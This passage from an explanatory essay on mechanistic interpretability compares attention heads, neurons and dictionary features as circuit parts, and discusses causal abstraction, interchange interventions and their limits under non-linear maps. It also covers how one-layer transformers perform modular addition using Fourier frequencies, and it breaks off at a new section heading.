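Establishing the general explanation takes more than one word. An experimenter could patch in the letter contribution from "snake" or "silver", which corresponds to swapping scarlet for crimson, and check that the model still answers S. They could then patch in the contribution from "tall", which corresponds to swapping scarlet for blue, and check that the answer changes to T. If two words supplied the same total but led to different answers, the total would be too coarse a variable, and the explanation would need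 to include whatever distinguished the words.

A different question about the same word could reverse the result. The encyclopedia describes a similar case, in which Sophie's cousin Alice pecks only at scarlet. Suppose we ask why the model gives "long" as the opposite of "short". Starting with S can't explain that, because "snake" and "silver" also start with S. We would look instead at the part of feature 1085 that made no difference to the spelling, which a dictionary too small to have a feature for "short" would probably miss.

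## Attention heads or learned features as the parts of a circuit

A neuron or a feature usually accounts for one step in a computation. To explain how a model gets from a prompt to an answer, researchers draw a circuit, and they have to choose its parts. Some use parts that the architecture defines, such as attention heads, and others use features from a learned dictionary.

Mueller and colleagues compare candidate parts by how fine-grained they are, whether they are causal bottlenecks (places that information must pass through) and whether they belong to the model or come from a second network trained on it. The residual stream after a layer is a bottleneck but very coarse. A head is finer, though information can flow around it. Researchers must also weigh how easily people can interpret the parts against the computing needed to find them.

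### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. On 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, it gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average gap between the two scores was 3.56.

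A simple algorithm solves the task by listing the names, removing any that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. To find out whether heads carry out these steps, the researchers developed path patching. Ordinary patching changes a head's output for everything downstream, so it can't separate a direct influence from one that passes through other heads. Path patching changes the output only along chosen routes, such as the direct route to the final scores. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names, none of them repeated.

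The researchers worked backwards from the output and found that three late heads had the largest direct effect in favour of "Mary". These heads attended mostly to "Mary" and copied whatever name they attended to, so the researchers called them name movers. Four earlier heads determined where the name movers attended, and those four depended on heads that detect a repeated name. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

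| Class of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copies information about the first "John" to the next word |
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", attends to the first and records its position |
| Induction | Does the same job by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | Steers the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and raises its score |
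| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Takes over if the name movers are disabled |

When the researchers set the attention heads outside the circuit to their average values, the gap between the names was 87% of the full model's, although Miller and colleagues later showed that this figure depends on the scoring method. The circuit contains no MLPs, but the researchers left them running throughout. The model could not do the task at all without the MLPs after the first layer.

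When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the gap unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because backup heads began copying the name. A circuit without these backups can therefore be faithful and still omit much of what the model can do. To test for such omissions, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the remaining gaps. The gaps stayed close when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found differences of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original gap.

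The circuit did help the researchers predict the model's mistakes. Since the model relies on repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. Inserting another "John" instead caused no such increase.

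### When a head is too coarse, and when it is fine enough

The S-inhibition heads carry two signals. One contains the repeated name and steers the name movers away from that name wherever it occurs. The other contains the position of the name's first occurrence and steers them away from that position, whatever name is there.

Suppose an experimenter runs the original sentence but patches in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The repeated name is still John, but it now occurs first, where the original sentence has "Mary", so only the position signal changes. Patching from "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" changes only the name signal. Using altered sentences that separated the signals this way, Wang and colleagues found that both matter and position matters more. Together, the signals accounted for the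 whole average difference between the name movers' attention to "Mary" and to "John".

The claim that the S-inhibition heads made the model prefer "Mary" is true but can be too coarse. If the comparison sentence differs only in the order of the names, the position signal made the difference, and the claim does not mention that signal. Someone who knew only which heads were responsible could not predict whether changing the order of the names or changing the repeated name would have the larger effect.

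A name mover head may not need to be split into features. If the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" depends only on the head's total contribution, then that total is the proportionate cause, as it was for the five neurons that favour "Austin". In that case, splitting the total into features adds detail that doesn't help explain the gap. The split could still help answer another question, such as why the model wrote "Mary" rather than some third name.

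Researchers can divide a head into smaller parts without training a dictionary. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, can score each channel (one number in the head's output) instead of the whole head. The channels are already part of the model, but a signal may be spread over several of them, each of which may also carry parts of other signals. Separating the name from the position may therefore require a learned direction.

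### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues use a four-step method to build circuits from learned directions, treating dictionary features as if they were parts of the model.

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in each layer. Rewrite every activation vector as its features plus the error term, which leaves the model's output unchanged.
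2. Run the model on paired inputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and estimate how much patching each feature or error term would change the verb preference.
3. Average the estimates over many pairs and keep the parts whose effect exceeds a threshold.
4. Estimate the effect of each connection in a similar way, and keep the strong ones.

The estimates average gradients over ten steps because a single gradient underestimates effects in the earliest layers. Arora and colleagues' first estimates for neurons used the same averaging.

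On four kinds of subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance from layer 2 onwards, whereas accounting for half of it took about 1,500 neurons. This comparison overstates the advantage of features. The "neurons" included entries of the layers' output vectors, which Arora and colleagues later found makes neuron circuits much larger. Each error term also counted as one part, although it is a whole vector that may carry any number of signals. Marks and colleagues accept that counting error terms this way makes the comparison unfair. When they removed the error terms for the residual stream, the circuits' performance fell severely.

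Making a circuit small enough to read can also make it less faithful to the full model. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete", raising the threshold for including parts left a circuit of 86, few enough to label by hand. The labels describe a plausible algorithm, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, where 1 would match the full model.

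Specific parts are useful when someone wants to remove one signal and keep another. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender alone was enough to identify the profession. The classifier's circuit contained 67 features, and a person judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession. Removing those 55 raised accuracy on a balanced set of biographies from 61.9% to 88.5%. Removing an attention head that carried both gender and profession would have removed both signals.

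### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to draw an attribution graph, a circuit of features for a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues used this method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

The method starts with a transcoder, a network trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. An autoencoder describes a state of the model, while a transcoder can stand in for a step of the computation. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output in that layer and every later one:

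ŷₙ = W₁ₙa₁ + W₂ₙa₂ + … + Wₙₙaₙ

where ŷₙ is the predicted MLP output in layer n, aₖ lists the activations of the features that read at layer k, and Wₖₙ contains the directions they write to layer n.

Replacing every MLP with these predictions gives a *replacement model*. The largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test set excluded prompts that were very easy for the original model or that it got wrong.

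Because the replacement model matches the original's output only about half the time, Ameisen and colleagues adjust it to the prompt they are studying. They add the features' reconstruction error back as a constant at each layer and position. They also freeze the attention weights and the scaling factors that normalise the residual stream at their values from the original run. The adjusted model then gives exactly the same output as the original, but this agreement is built in, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

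Freezing those values makes the direct interactions between features linear. The total input to a feature t, before its activation threshold, is

hₜ = Σ aₛwₛₜ

where the sum runs over the earlier features, prompt tokens and error terms, aₛ is the activation of source s (1 for a token or an error) and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t. Each term becomes an arrow in the graph. Error terms have arrows going out but none coming in, so nobody can trace the computation back beyond them.

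The full graph can have millions of arrows, and the researchers prune it by how strongly each part influences the output along all paths. By default, they keep the parts responsible for about 80% of the total influence and then the arrows responsible for about 98% of what remains. The table shows how different thresholds affect the graph for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important parts comes from parts that remain in the graph, excluding error terms.

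| Influence kept when pruning parts | Parts left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A pruned graph may still be too detailed for the question. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, and all three promote the same later features. Only the initial D matters here, so the researchers merged the three into one "supernode". By the standard of proportionality, which of the three was active is unnecessary detail. The researchers had to group the features by hand, which takes a lot of work and probably loses some information. Prompts are also harder to compare. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve.

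The graph describes the adjusted replacement model, so researchers have to check it against the original. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When the researchers disturbed both models in the same way, the changes were similar one layer later but diverged over subsequent layers, so a long chain of arrows needs more checking than a single arrow.

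Freezing attention creates a different problem, which is that the graph does not explain why the model attended to a particular word. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model outputs "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" without showing why the model attended there. For the indirect-object task, the same limitation would hide the main effect of the S-inhibition heads, which is to change where the name movers attend. The graph would trace "Mary" in the output to "Mary" in the prompt but leave out why the model didn't copy "John".

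Error terms can also hide the very thing a researcher most wants to explain. In one test, a request for malware used scrambled spelling and capitals, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Almost all the graph's nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not tell what triggered the refusal.

### Heads, neurons and features on the same tasks

An experimenter who overwrites a head's output changes exactly the part named in the explanation. Changing a feature is less direct because the feature belongs to a learned decomposition, and Joshi and colleagues point out that this decomposition may not be the only one.

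*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits at different grains on six tasks, including addition and the indirect-object task. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers took the 10% of parts with the highest estimated effects as that example's circuit. They defined the task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. They measured how much of each example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit, and how much more accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit than when they ablated another task's. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B.

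| Parts of the circuit | Recurring share of an example's circuit | Extra loss from ablating the task's own circuit (% of original accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2 |
| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7 |
| Dictionary features | 17.3% on average | 28.3 |

The coarse circuits are stable across examples but differ little from task to task. This seems to be due more to MLP blocks than to heads. At least 83% of the parts in Gemma's coarse circuits were MLP blocks, and disabling most of a model's MLP blocks would hurt performance on almost any task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and only three of them were heads. A test of circuits made only of heads might therefore give a different result.

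Feature circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons. However, the researchers took the top 10% of all neurons but only the top 10% of features whose activation differed between the paired inputs, a much smaller pool. They also left in place the error terms, which contained up to 53% of the variance in a layer.

The circuit found also depends on the search method. In the same study, the circuits of heads and MLP blocks that two methods found for the same task were less similar than the circuits that one method found for two different tasks. Makou and colleagues found that one common method's circuits needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections as another's to be similarly faithful. Circuit sizes from studies that used different search methods are therefore a poor guide to which kind of part is best.

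The indirect-object results for Gemma help explain why features recur so little. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own most influential features reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. The researchers conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples.

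A feature for the name "Mary" may be a proportionate cause of GPT-2 small writing "Mary" in one sentence. But it is too specific to explain why the model picks the right name in general, just as scarlet is too specific to explain why Sophie the pigeon pecks, since she pecks at any shade of red. The name mover heads explain the general behavior better because they copy whichever name they attend to. Researchers can therefore start with heads and divide a head into smaller parts only when the signals it carries have different effects on the outcome they want to explain.

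## Algorithm variables and the test of causal abstraction

An explanation can also cite the variables of an algorithm. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object task, one such variable records which name occurs twice.

An algorithm can give the same answers as a network even if the network works quite differently. Researchers use causal abstraction to test whether the network's internal states play the causal role of the algorithm's variables. Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one, in which interventions on the simple model match interventions on the detailed one.

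### Two causal models and a map between them

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats both the network and the algorithm as sets of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the others. An *alignment* assigns each algorithm variable its own group of network variables, with no overlap between groups, and a map from the group's activations to a value of that variable. It ignores network variables that belong to no group.

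The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening first and translating afterwards gives the same result as translating first and intervening afterwards:

τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

where i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm. The equation has to hold for every intervention that the alignment translates, so agreement on ordinary runs is not enough.

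Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment breaks down into three operations, which drop variables, merge several variables into one, or merge several values of one variable. They connect merging values with Yablo's pigeon, and say that a model's grain should allow causes to be proportional to their effects. But their definition includes no rule for when to stop merging. One of their examples is bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours. A model of it can include every comparison, only the list after each pass, or only the sorted list at the end, and each coarser model is an exact abstraction of the more detailed ones.

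To test an alignment, researchers use interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. They run the network on a *source* input, copy one group's activations into a run on a *base* input, and read the output. They then copy the corresponding variable's value between runs of the algorithm on the same two inputs. Interchange accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, a swap changes nothing, and the score only measures how well the algorithm reproduces the network's ordinary behaviour.

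On a small task, researchers can try every swap. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that computes whether two pairs of shapes are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for the second. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, so there are 81³ = 531,441 ways to choose a base and a separate source for each variable. The network and the algorithm gave the same output in every case.

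### The majority of three bits

A still smaller network makes it possible to compare variables of different grain. Suppose it outputs the majority of three bits, a, b and c. Three hidden neurons hold one bit each, and the output is 1 if at least two of them are 1. Here are three models of how it treats a and b:

- Model S has a variable for the sum a + b, and outputs 1 if this sum plus c is at least 2.
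- Model T has a variable only for whether a + b is at least 1, and outputs 1 if it is and c is also 1.
- Model F keeps a and b apart, and outputs the majority of a, b and c.

An experimenter aligns each model's variable (in F, the pair of values) with the neurons for a and b, then copies both neurons' activations from a run on a source input into a run on a base input. The eight possible inputs give 64 pairs of base and source. After each swap, the network outputs the majority value among the source's a, the source's b and the base's c.

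Models S and F match the network on all 64 pairs. Model T matches it on 56, or 87.5%. T fails when the source has a = b = 1 and the base has c = 0. The network then outputs 1, because two of its bits are 1, while T outputs 0, because it outputs 1 only when c = 1. Two of the eight sources have a = b = 1 and four of the eight bases have c = 0, so T fails on eight pairs.

Model T merges two of the sum's three values, 1 and 2. The table also includes the other two ways to merge a pair of values, each with an output rule that performs as well as any other.

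| Variable for a and b | Rule for the output | All 64 pairs | The 32 pairs with c = 1 in the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both values, kept apart (F) | Majority of a, b and c | 100% | 100% |
| The sum (S) | 1 if the sum plus c is at least 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Whether at least one is 1 (T) | 1 if so and c is 1 | 87.5% | 100% |
| Whether both are 1 | 1 if so, otherwise c | 87.5% | 75% |
| Whether they are equal | 1 if so, otherwise c | 75% | 75% |

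Over all inputs, the sum is the coarsest variable that accounts for the output. But suppose we only want to explain the output for base inputs with c = 1. One more 1 is then enough for a majority, so sums of 1 and 2 have the same effect, and T also scores 100%. Model S still distinguishes the two sums, but that difference doesn't affect the output here, just as the difference between scarlet and crimson doesn't affect Sophie's response. If the base inputs all had c = 0, the coarsest adequate variable would be whether both bits are 1.

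This surplus detail does not show up in the scores. S gets 100% whether or not its distinction between 1 and 2 matters, and F gets 100% even though its distinction between a being the only 1 and b being the only 1 never matters.

### One half of proportionality

A perfect score shows that a variable is *enough* for the effect, in Yablo's sense. If S passes, any two sources with the same sum lead to the same output in every base, so further detail about a and b is irrelevant once the sum is fixed. T fails the test over all inputs because it omits detail that still affects the output.

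Proportionality also requires the variable to contain no surplus detail, and interchange accuracy does not test this. A finer variable preserves every distinction a coarser one makes, so it can predict the results of the same swaps.

Suppose an algorithm for verb agreement in a language model has a variable that records the whole subject, such as "keys" or "children", instead of only its number. If the number is enough to determine the verb's form, the more detailed variable will score as well as one that records only number. An experimenter who tested only the detailed variable could wrongly conclude that the verb's form depends on which noun the subject is.

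An exception arises when the network itself has already merged the values. A majority network might have one neuron for a + b instead of a neuron for each bit. Inputs where only a is 1 and inputs where only b is 1 would produce the same activation in this neuron, so no map could recover F's separate values from it, and F would fail Geiger and colleagues' definition. F's outputs would still match the network's on all 64 swaps, so an experimenter who looked only at the accuracy score would miss the failure.

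A variable that is too coarse can also be hard to detect if it rarely fails. T scores 87.5% if all 64 pairs are equally common, but it would score 97.5% if only a tenth of the base inputs had c = 0. Geiger and colleagues let the researcher choose how likely each intervention is, how to measure similarity between the two models, and how to summarise the results. They mention a version by Sander Beckers and colleagues that uses the largest discrepancy instead of an average. T would fail by that standard however rare the inputs that cause its errors were.

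### A complete trace of the computation

The most detailed model of a network is the network itself, which is trivially an exact abstraction of itself. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call the corresponding explanation of a single output, a trace of the entire computation that produced it, the "straightforward explanation". It is always available, and it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input.

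They also say it is typically not a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. The full record of Pythia-1b's activations on a single sentence is an example.

A stricter test of faithfulness would not exclude the trace. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate activations match the model's at each layer. Unlike a test that compares only outputs, this rules out an algorithm that reaches the right answers by the wrong steps. But the trace consists of the model's own activations, so it matches them perfectly.

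### Variables spread over several neurons

The majority network is unusually convenient because each neuron holds one bit. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which two neurons together hold two bits, rotated by 20 degrees. If only the first bit is 1, the activations are about 0.94 and −0.34. If only the second is 1, they are about 0.34 and 0.94. Each activation depends on both bits, so you can't copy just one bit by copying one neuron's activation.

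An experimenter can get around this by rotating the pair of activations back by 20 degrees, swapping one of the resulting coordinates, and undoing the rotation. In a trained network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so a method called distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to learn one that makes the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible.

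The extra freedom can reveal real structure. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a network that learned to compare two pairs of objects. Researchers could not align the algorithm's variables with sets of its neurons, but succeeded after rotating a hidden layer.

A rotation is a linear map, so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. But the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear. Geiger and colleagues decline to add this requirement because it might exclude meaningful structure. For example, some small recurrent networks that repeat sequences store them in a non-linear form that researchers compare to the layers of an onion.

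### When almost any algorithm passes

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no restriction on the map except that it be reversible, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even if the list is infinite.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
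3. In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions suggest why the result holds. If each input produces a distinct state in a layer, a sufficiently complex map can work like a lookup table, identifying the input and assigning the value the algorithm's variable would have. After a swap, the map needs to produce a state from which the rest of the network gives the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable but accept that the second and third fail in some settings.

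Even under the theorem, model T would fail the test, because it gives the wrong answer when a = b = 1 and c = 0 even without a swap. But many algorithms that give the right answers by steps the network does not take would pass.

Sutter and colleagues also tested maps of different power, first on a small three-layer network they had trained to compare two pairs of vectors. With linear maps, interchange accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept the algorithm's variables. With a non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location had depended on the choice of map. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights.

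They then tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on completing a sentence with the indirect object. Their algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the two names occur in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size.

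The largest model began to master the task at around training step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance, but a non-linear map with eight layers had almost perfect accuracy throughout training. A model with random weights has learned no algorithm for choosing names, so the non-linear map itself must have supplied much of the computation that the experimenters were looking for.

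The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it. For the comparison task, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies the first of the four vectors and does all the comparing in one later step. This algorithm scored about 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the network contained the necessary information and that the non-linear map was not powerful enough to use it.

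These results also weaken interchange accuracy as a test of whether a variable is enough for the effect, the half of proportionality it seemed to test. A score of 100% is good evidence of this when the map is simple, but we may learn little about the network from the same score if the map is powerful enough to do the task by itself.

### Several algorithms in one small network

More than one algorithm can pass the test even when the maps are simple. Swaps can still reveal errors in a model that its ordinary outputs don't. For example, a fourth model of the majority network first adds b and c and then adds a. It gives the right output for all eight inputs, but if an experimenter aligns its sum of b and c with the neurons for a and b, it correctly predicts only 40 of the 64 swaps, or 62.5%.

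In this case, only the alignment was wrong. Once the experimenter aligns the sum with the neurons for b and c, the model scores 100%. A model that first adds a and c would also score 100% if its sum were aligned with the neurons for a and c. There are therefore three accounts of which bits the network adds first, all perfectly accurate and equally coarse, although the network adds all three bits at once.

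Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this kind of ambiguity systematically. They trained networks on Boolean functions, which take bits and return a bit, and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Explanations failed to be unique in four ways:

- several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour;
- a single circuit had several interpretations;
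- several algorithms matched the network under interventions; and
- a single algorithm matched different subspaces of the network's activations.

The second kind can arise just from how one labels a neuron's states. Suppose a unit's output is low only when both its inputs are low. The unit computes "or" if "low" means 0, but it computes "and" if "low" means 1, even though its physical behaviour is the same in both cases.

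Méloux and colleagues ask whether explanations need to be unique, or whether one could require only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or allow people to manipulate it. Proportionality seems compatible with dropping uniqueness, since two descriptions can be equally proportional. The three models of the majority network all imply that the output depends on the total number of 1s, and a researcher can safely report this. The claim that the network adds a and b *first* goes further than the swaps justify. If two surviving algorithms predict different results for an intervention that nobody has tried, the researcher can try it.

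### Simpler maps and new inputs

One response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues think this may be advisable when there is reason to believe the network encodes the relevant information linearly. They found it suggestive that linear maps tracked the language model's real progress, but could not turn this intuition into a formal argument. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

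A linear restriction could also miss a variable that the network uses. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly, so the restriction is a reasonable starting point for such models. They expect suitable restrictions to differ between kinds of system, such as brains and artificial networks.

Another response is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on a completely different set, its accuracy was low. It had done well on ordinary held-out examples, which were new sentences with familiar names. A map that works like a lookup table can succeed on such sentences but fail on new names because it has no entries for them.

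Variables that researchers find with linear maps can help them predict a model's behaviour on new kinds of input. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues on variations of familiar tasks. In one task, a model decides whether a price lies between two numbers, and the variation changes the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. Models tended to answer correctly when they had matched the new input to a variable they already used.

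The theorem also revives an older dispute. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed, the claim that an object implements a computation is trivial. A common reply was that the mapping must preserve causes and effects as well as the sequence of states. Geiger, Harding and Icard defend a version of this reply, in which a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system, possibly after a reversible change of variables. Sutter and colleagues' theorem suggests that even this condition is easy to meet.

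Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the problem with a small circuit that compares two pairs of bits. Its first inner variable, D₁, records whether the first pair matches. Its second, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four bits, and the output copies D₂. No part of the circuit computes whether the second pair matches. But D₁ and D₂ are equal exactly when the second pair matches, so a reversible map can recover that information and make the circuit look as if it compares each pair separately and then compares the results.

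The interventions show how artificial this description is. To set "the first pair matches" to a chosen value, an experimenter has to rewrite the rule for D₂ so that it no longer depends on the first pair, because overwriting a stored value is not enough. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that many people would deny that the circuit implements the step-by-step algorithm, but their condition does not rule out this implementation. They are still inclined to treat the condition as sufficient for implementation, because it identifies interventions that control the system as the algorithm predicts. They suggest that the theorem could be good news, since it provides a recipe for such control, although the interventions may be too complex for anyone to carry out.

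People usually want to know what a system will do in situations that nobody has tested, so a good explanation should carry over to those situations. An algorithm is more likely to carry over if the map linking it to the system relies on states that the system itself uses.

The working version of proportionality rules out the misleading description of the circuit more directly. Under it, an explanation can combine separate quantities only if they affect the outcome through a common route, and D₁ does not affect the outcome at all. This condition won't exclude every contrived map, however, because many of the activations that a map combines in a trained network do affect the output.

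### A preference for the simplest faithful model

If several models pass the test, we could choose the simplest. For the majority network, we would then choose S over F when we consider all inputs, and T over both when c is always 1 in the base.

The rule can't simply be to prefer the smallest model of the network's behaviour, though. A model that connects a, b and c directly to the output reproduces every ordinary output, and the swaps can't refute it because it has no intermediate variables to swap. Like the claim that something inside the network favoured "are", it describes almost nothing of what happens inside. The researcher therefore has to specify which internal states a model must cover, and compare only models that cover them.

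The rule must also take the complexity of the map into account. A variable with two values looks simple, but it is a poor simplification if finding it requires a second network that solves the task. One possible measure would add up three lengths:

total = length of the algorithm + length of the map + length of the list of exceptions

This follows the idea of minimum description length, which is to choose whatever gives the shortest complete description of the data. A complicated map would make the second term large, and a variable that was too coarse would make the third term large. The result would still depend on the language used for the descriptions, as it does when philosophers measure the naturalness of a property by the length of its definition. A short description also may not give any insight. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that compressing a file into a zip archive does not obviously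 help anyone understand it.

Researchers have formalised parts of this preference. For a single cause, the definition based on determinate intervention effects selects the coarsest variable that loses no information, and the causal information bottleneck penalises extra detail. Neither measures the complexity of a map between a whole network and an algorithm. Work on classifier probes offers several ways to do that: measuring how a probe's accuracy increases with its complexity, calculating description lengths, and checking how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels. Sutter and colleagues mention that an earlier study applied the memorisation check to causal abstraction, but they say the debate about probes was never resolved.

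Geiger, Harding and Icard favour algorithms that are simple, compact and general, and they connect this preference with evidence that networks and people learn by compressing information, but they don't turn it into a formal criterion. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest, as a rough standard, that the length of an explanation people can understand should grow more slowly than the number of parameters and should not depend on the number of inputs. A collection of traces and a lookup table both fail this standard because they get longer with every new input.

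Even without a settled measure, researchers can look for surplus detail by merging values and repeating the swaps. In model F, merging the case where only a is 1 with the case where only b is 1 gives model S and leaves the score at 100%. Merging sums of 1 and 2 would then lower the score to 87.5%, so researchers should stop at S unless the question is limited to base inputs with c = 1. In a language model, they should hold the map fixed while merging values and check the result on new kinds of input. They should also train the same kind of map on a randomly initialised copy of the model. If the copy scores as well as the trained model, the score is not evidence that training produced the variable.

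## Shared algorithms across models as an argument for coarser explanation

We can look for surplus detail in an explanation by training the network again. Two networks with the same design and training data usually end up with different weights, because training starts from random numbers. Suppose both learn the same algorithm for making verbs agree with their subjects, but the neurons responsible in one have no counterparts in the other. One could argue that the particular neurons are surplus detail, like the exact shade of red, and that the shared algorithm is the proportionate cause of the verb.

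This argument depends on the universality hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features, circuits or algorithms. Researchers have tested it most thoroughly on small networks that do modular addition, because they can reverse-engineer these networks almost completely.

### Putnam's peg

A similar argument in the philosophy of science dates to 1975, when Hilary Putnam asked why a square peg doesn't fit in a round hole. One answer gives the exact physical configuration of the peg and the hole, and another gives only their shapes. As *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* explains, the shapes screen off the configuration, because the peg still wouldn't have fitted if other arrangements of particles had made up the same shapes. The shape answer also applies to pegs of any rigid material. Weslake goes further and argues that even the laws of physics could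 have been different without affecting the explanation.

Whole sciences can be insensitive to lower-level details in this way. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, points out that discovering that matter is quantum rather than classical revolutionised physics but left ecology and geology largely unchanged.

Putnam's peg example supports two claims that are easily confused. The first is that a particular peg still wouldn't fit if its particles were rearranged but its shape stayed the same. The second is that wooden and steel pegs fail to fit for the same reason. Both claims are true of pegs, but for neural networks the second can be true without the first. If another network gives the same answer using different neurons, we still don't know what would happen if we changed the neurons in the first network.

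### How a network adds on a circle

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number p. A clock does this with p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on modular addition with p = 113. They trained the main network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

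This network places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores cos(wa) and sin(wa). Its attention heads and MLP then combine the two inputs according to the standard trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) expresses both in one formula using complex numbers, where multiplying the codes for the two inputs adds their angles.

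To read out the answer, the network gives each candidate c a score that contains

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This score is largest when c is the correct sum, but a single frequency barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1, because eight steps of 14 come to 112, almost a full turn of 113. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is off by 8 would score about 1.4.

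A weighted sum of these five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores significantly increased the network's error, while removing everything else reduced the error by 70%. Other kinds of networks also use a few such frequencies. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) describes them in recurrent networks, which read their inputs one at a time.

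### The clock and the pizza

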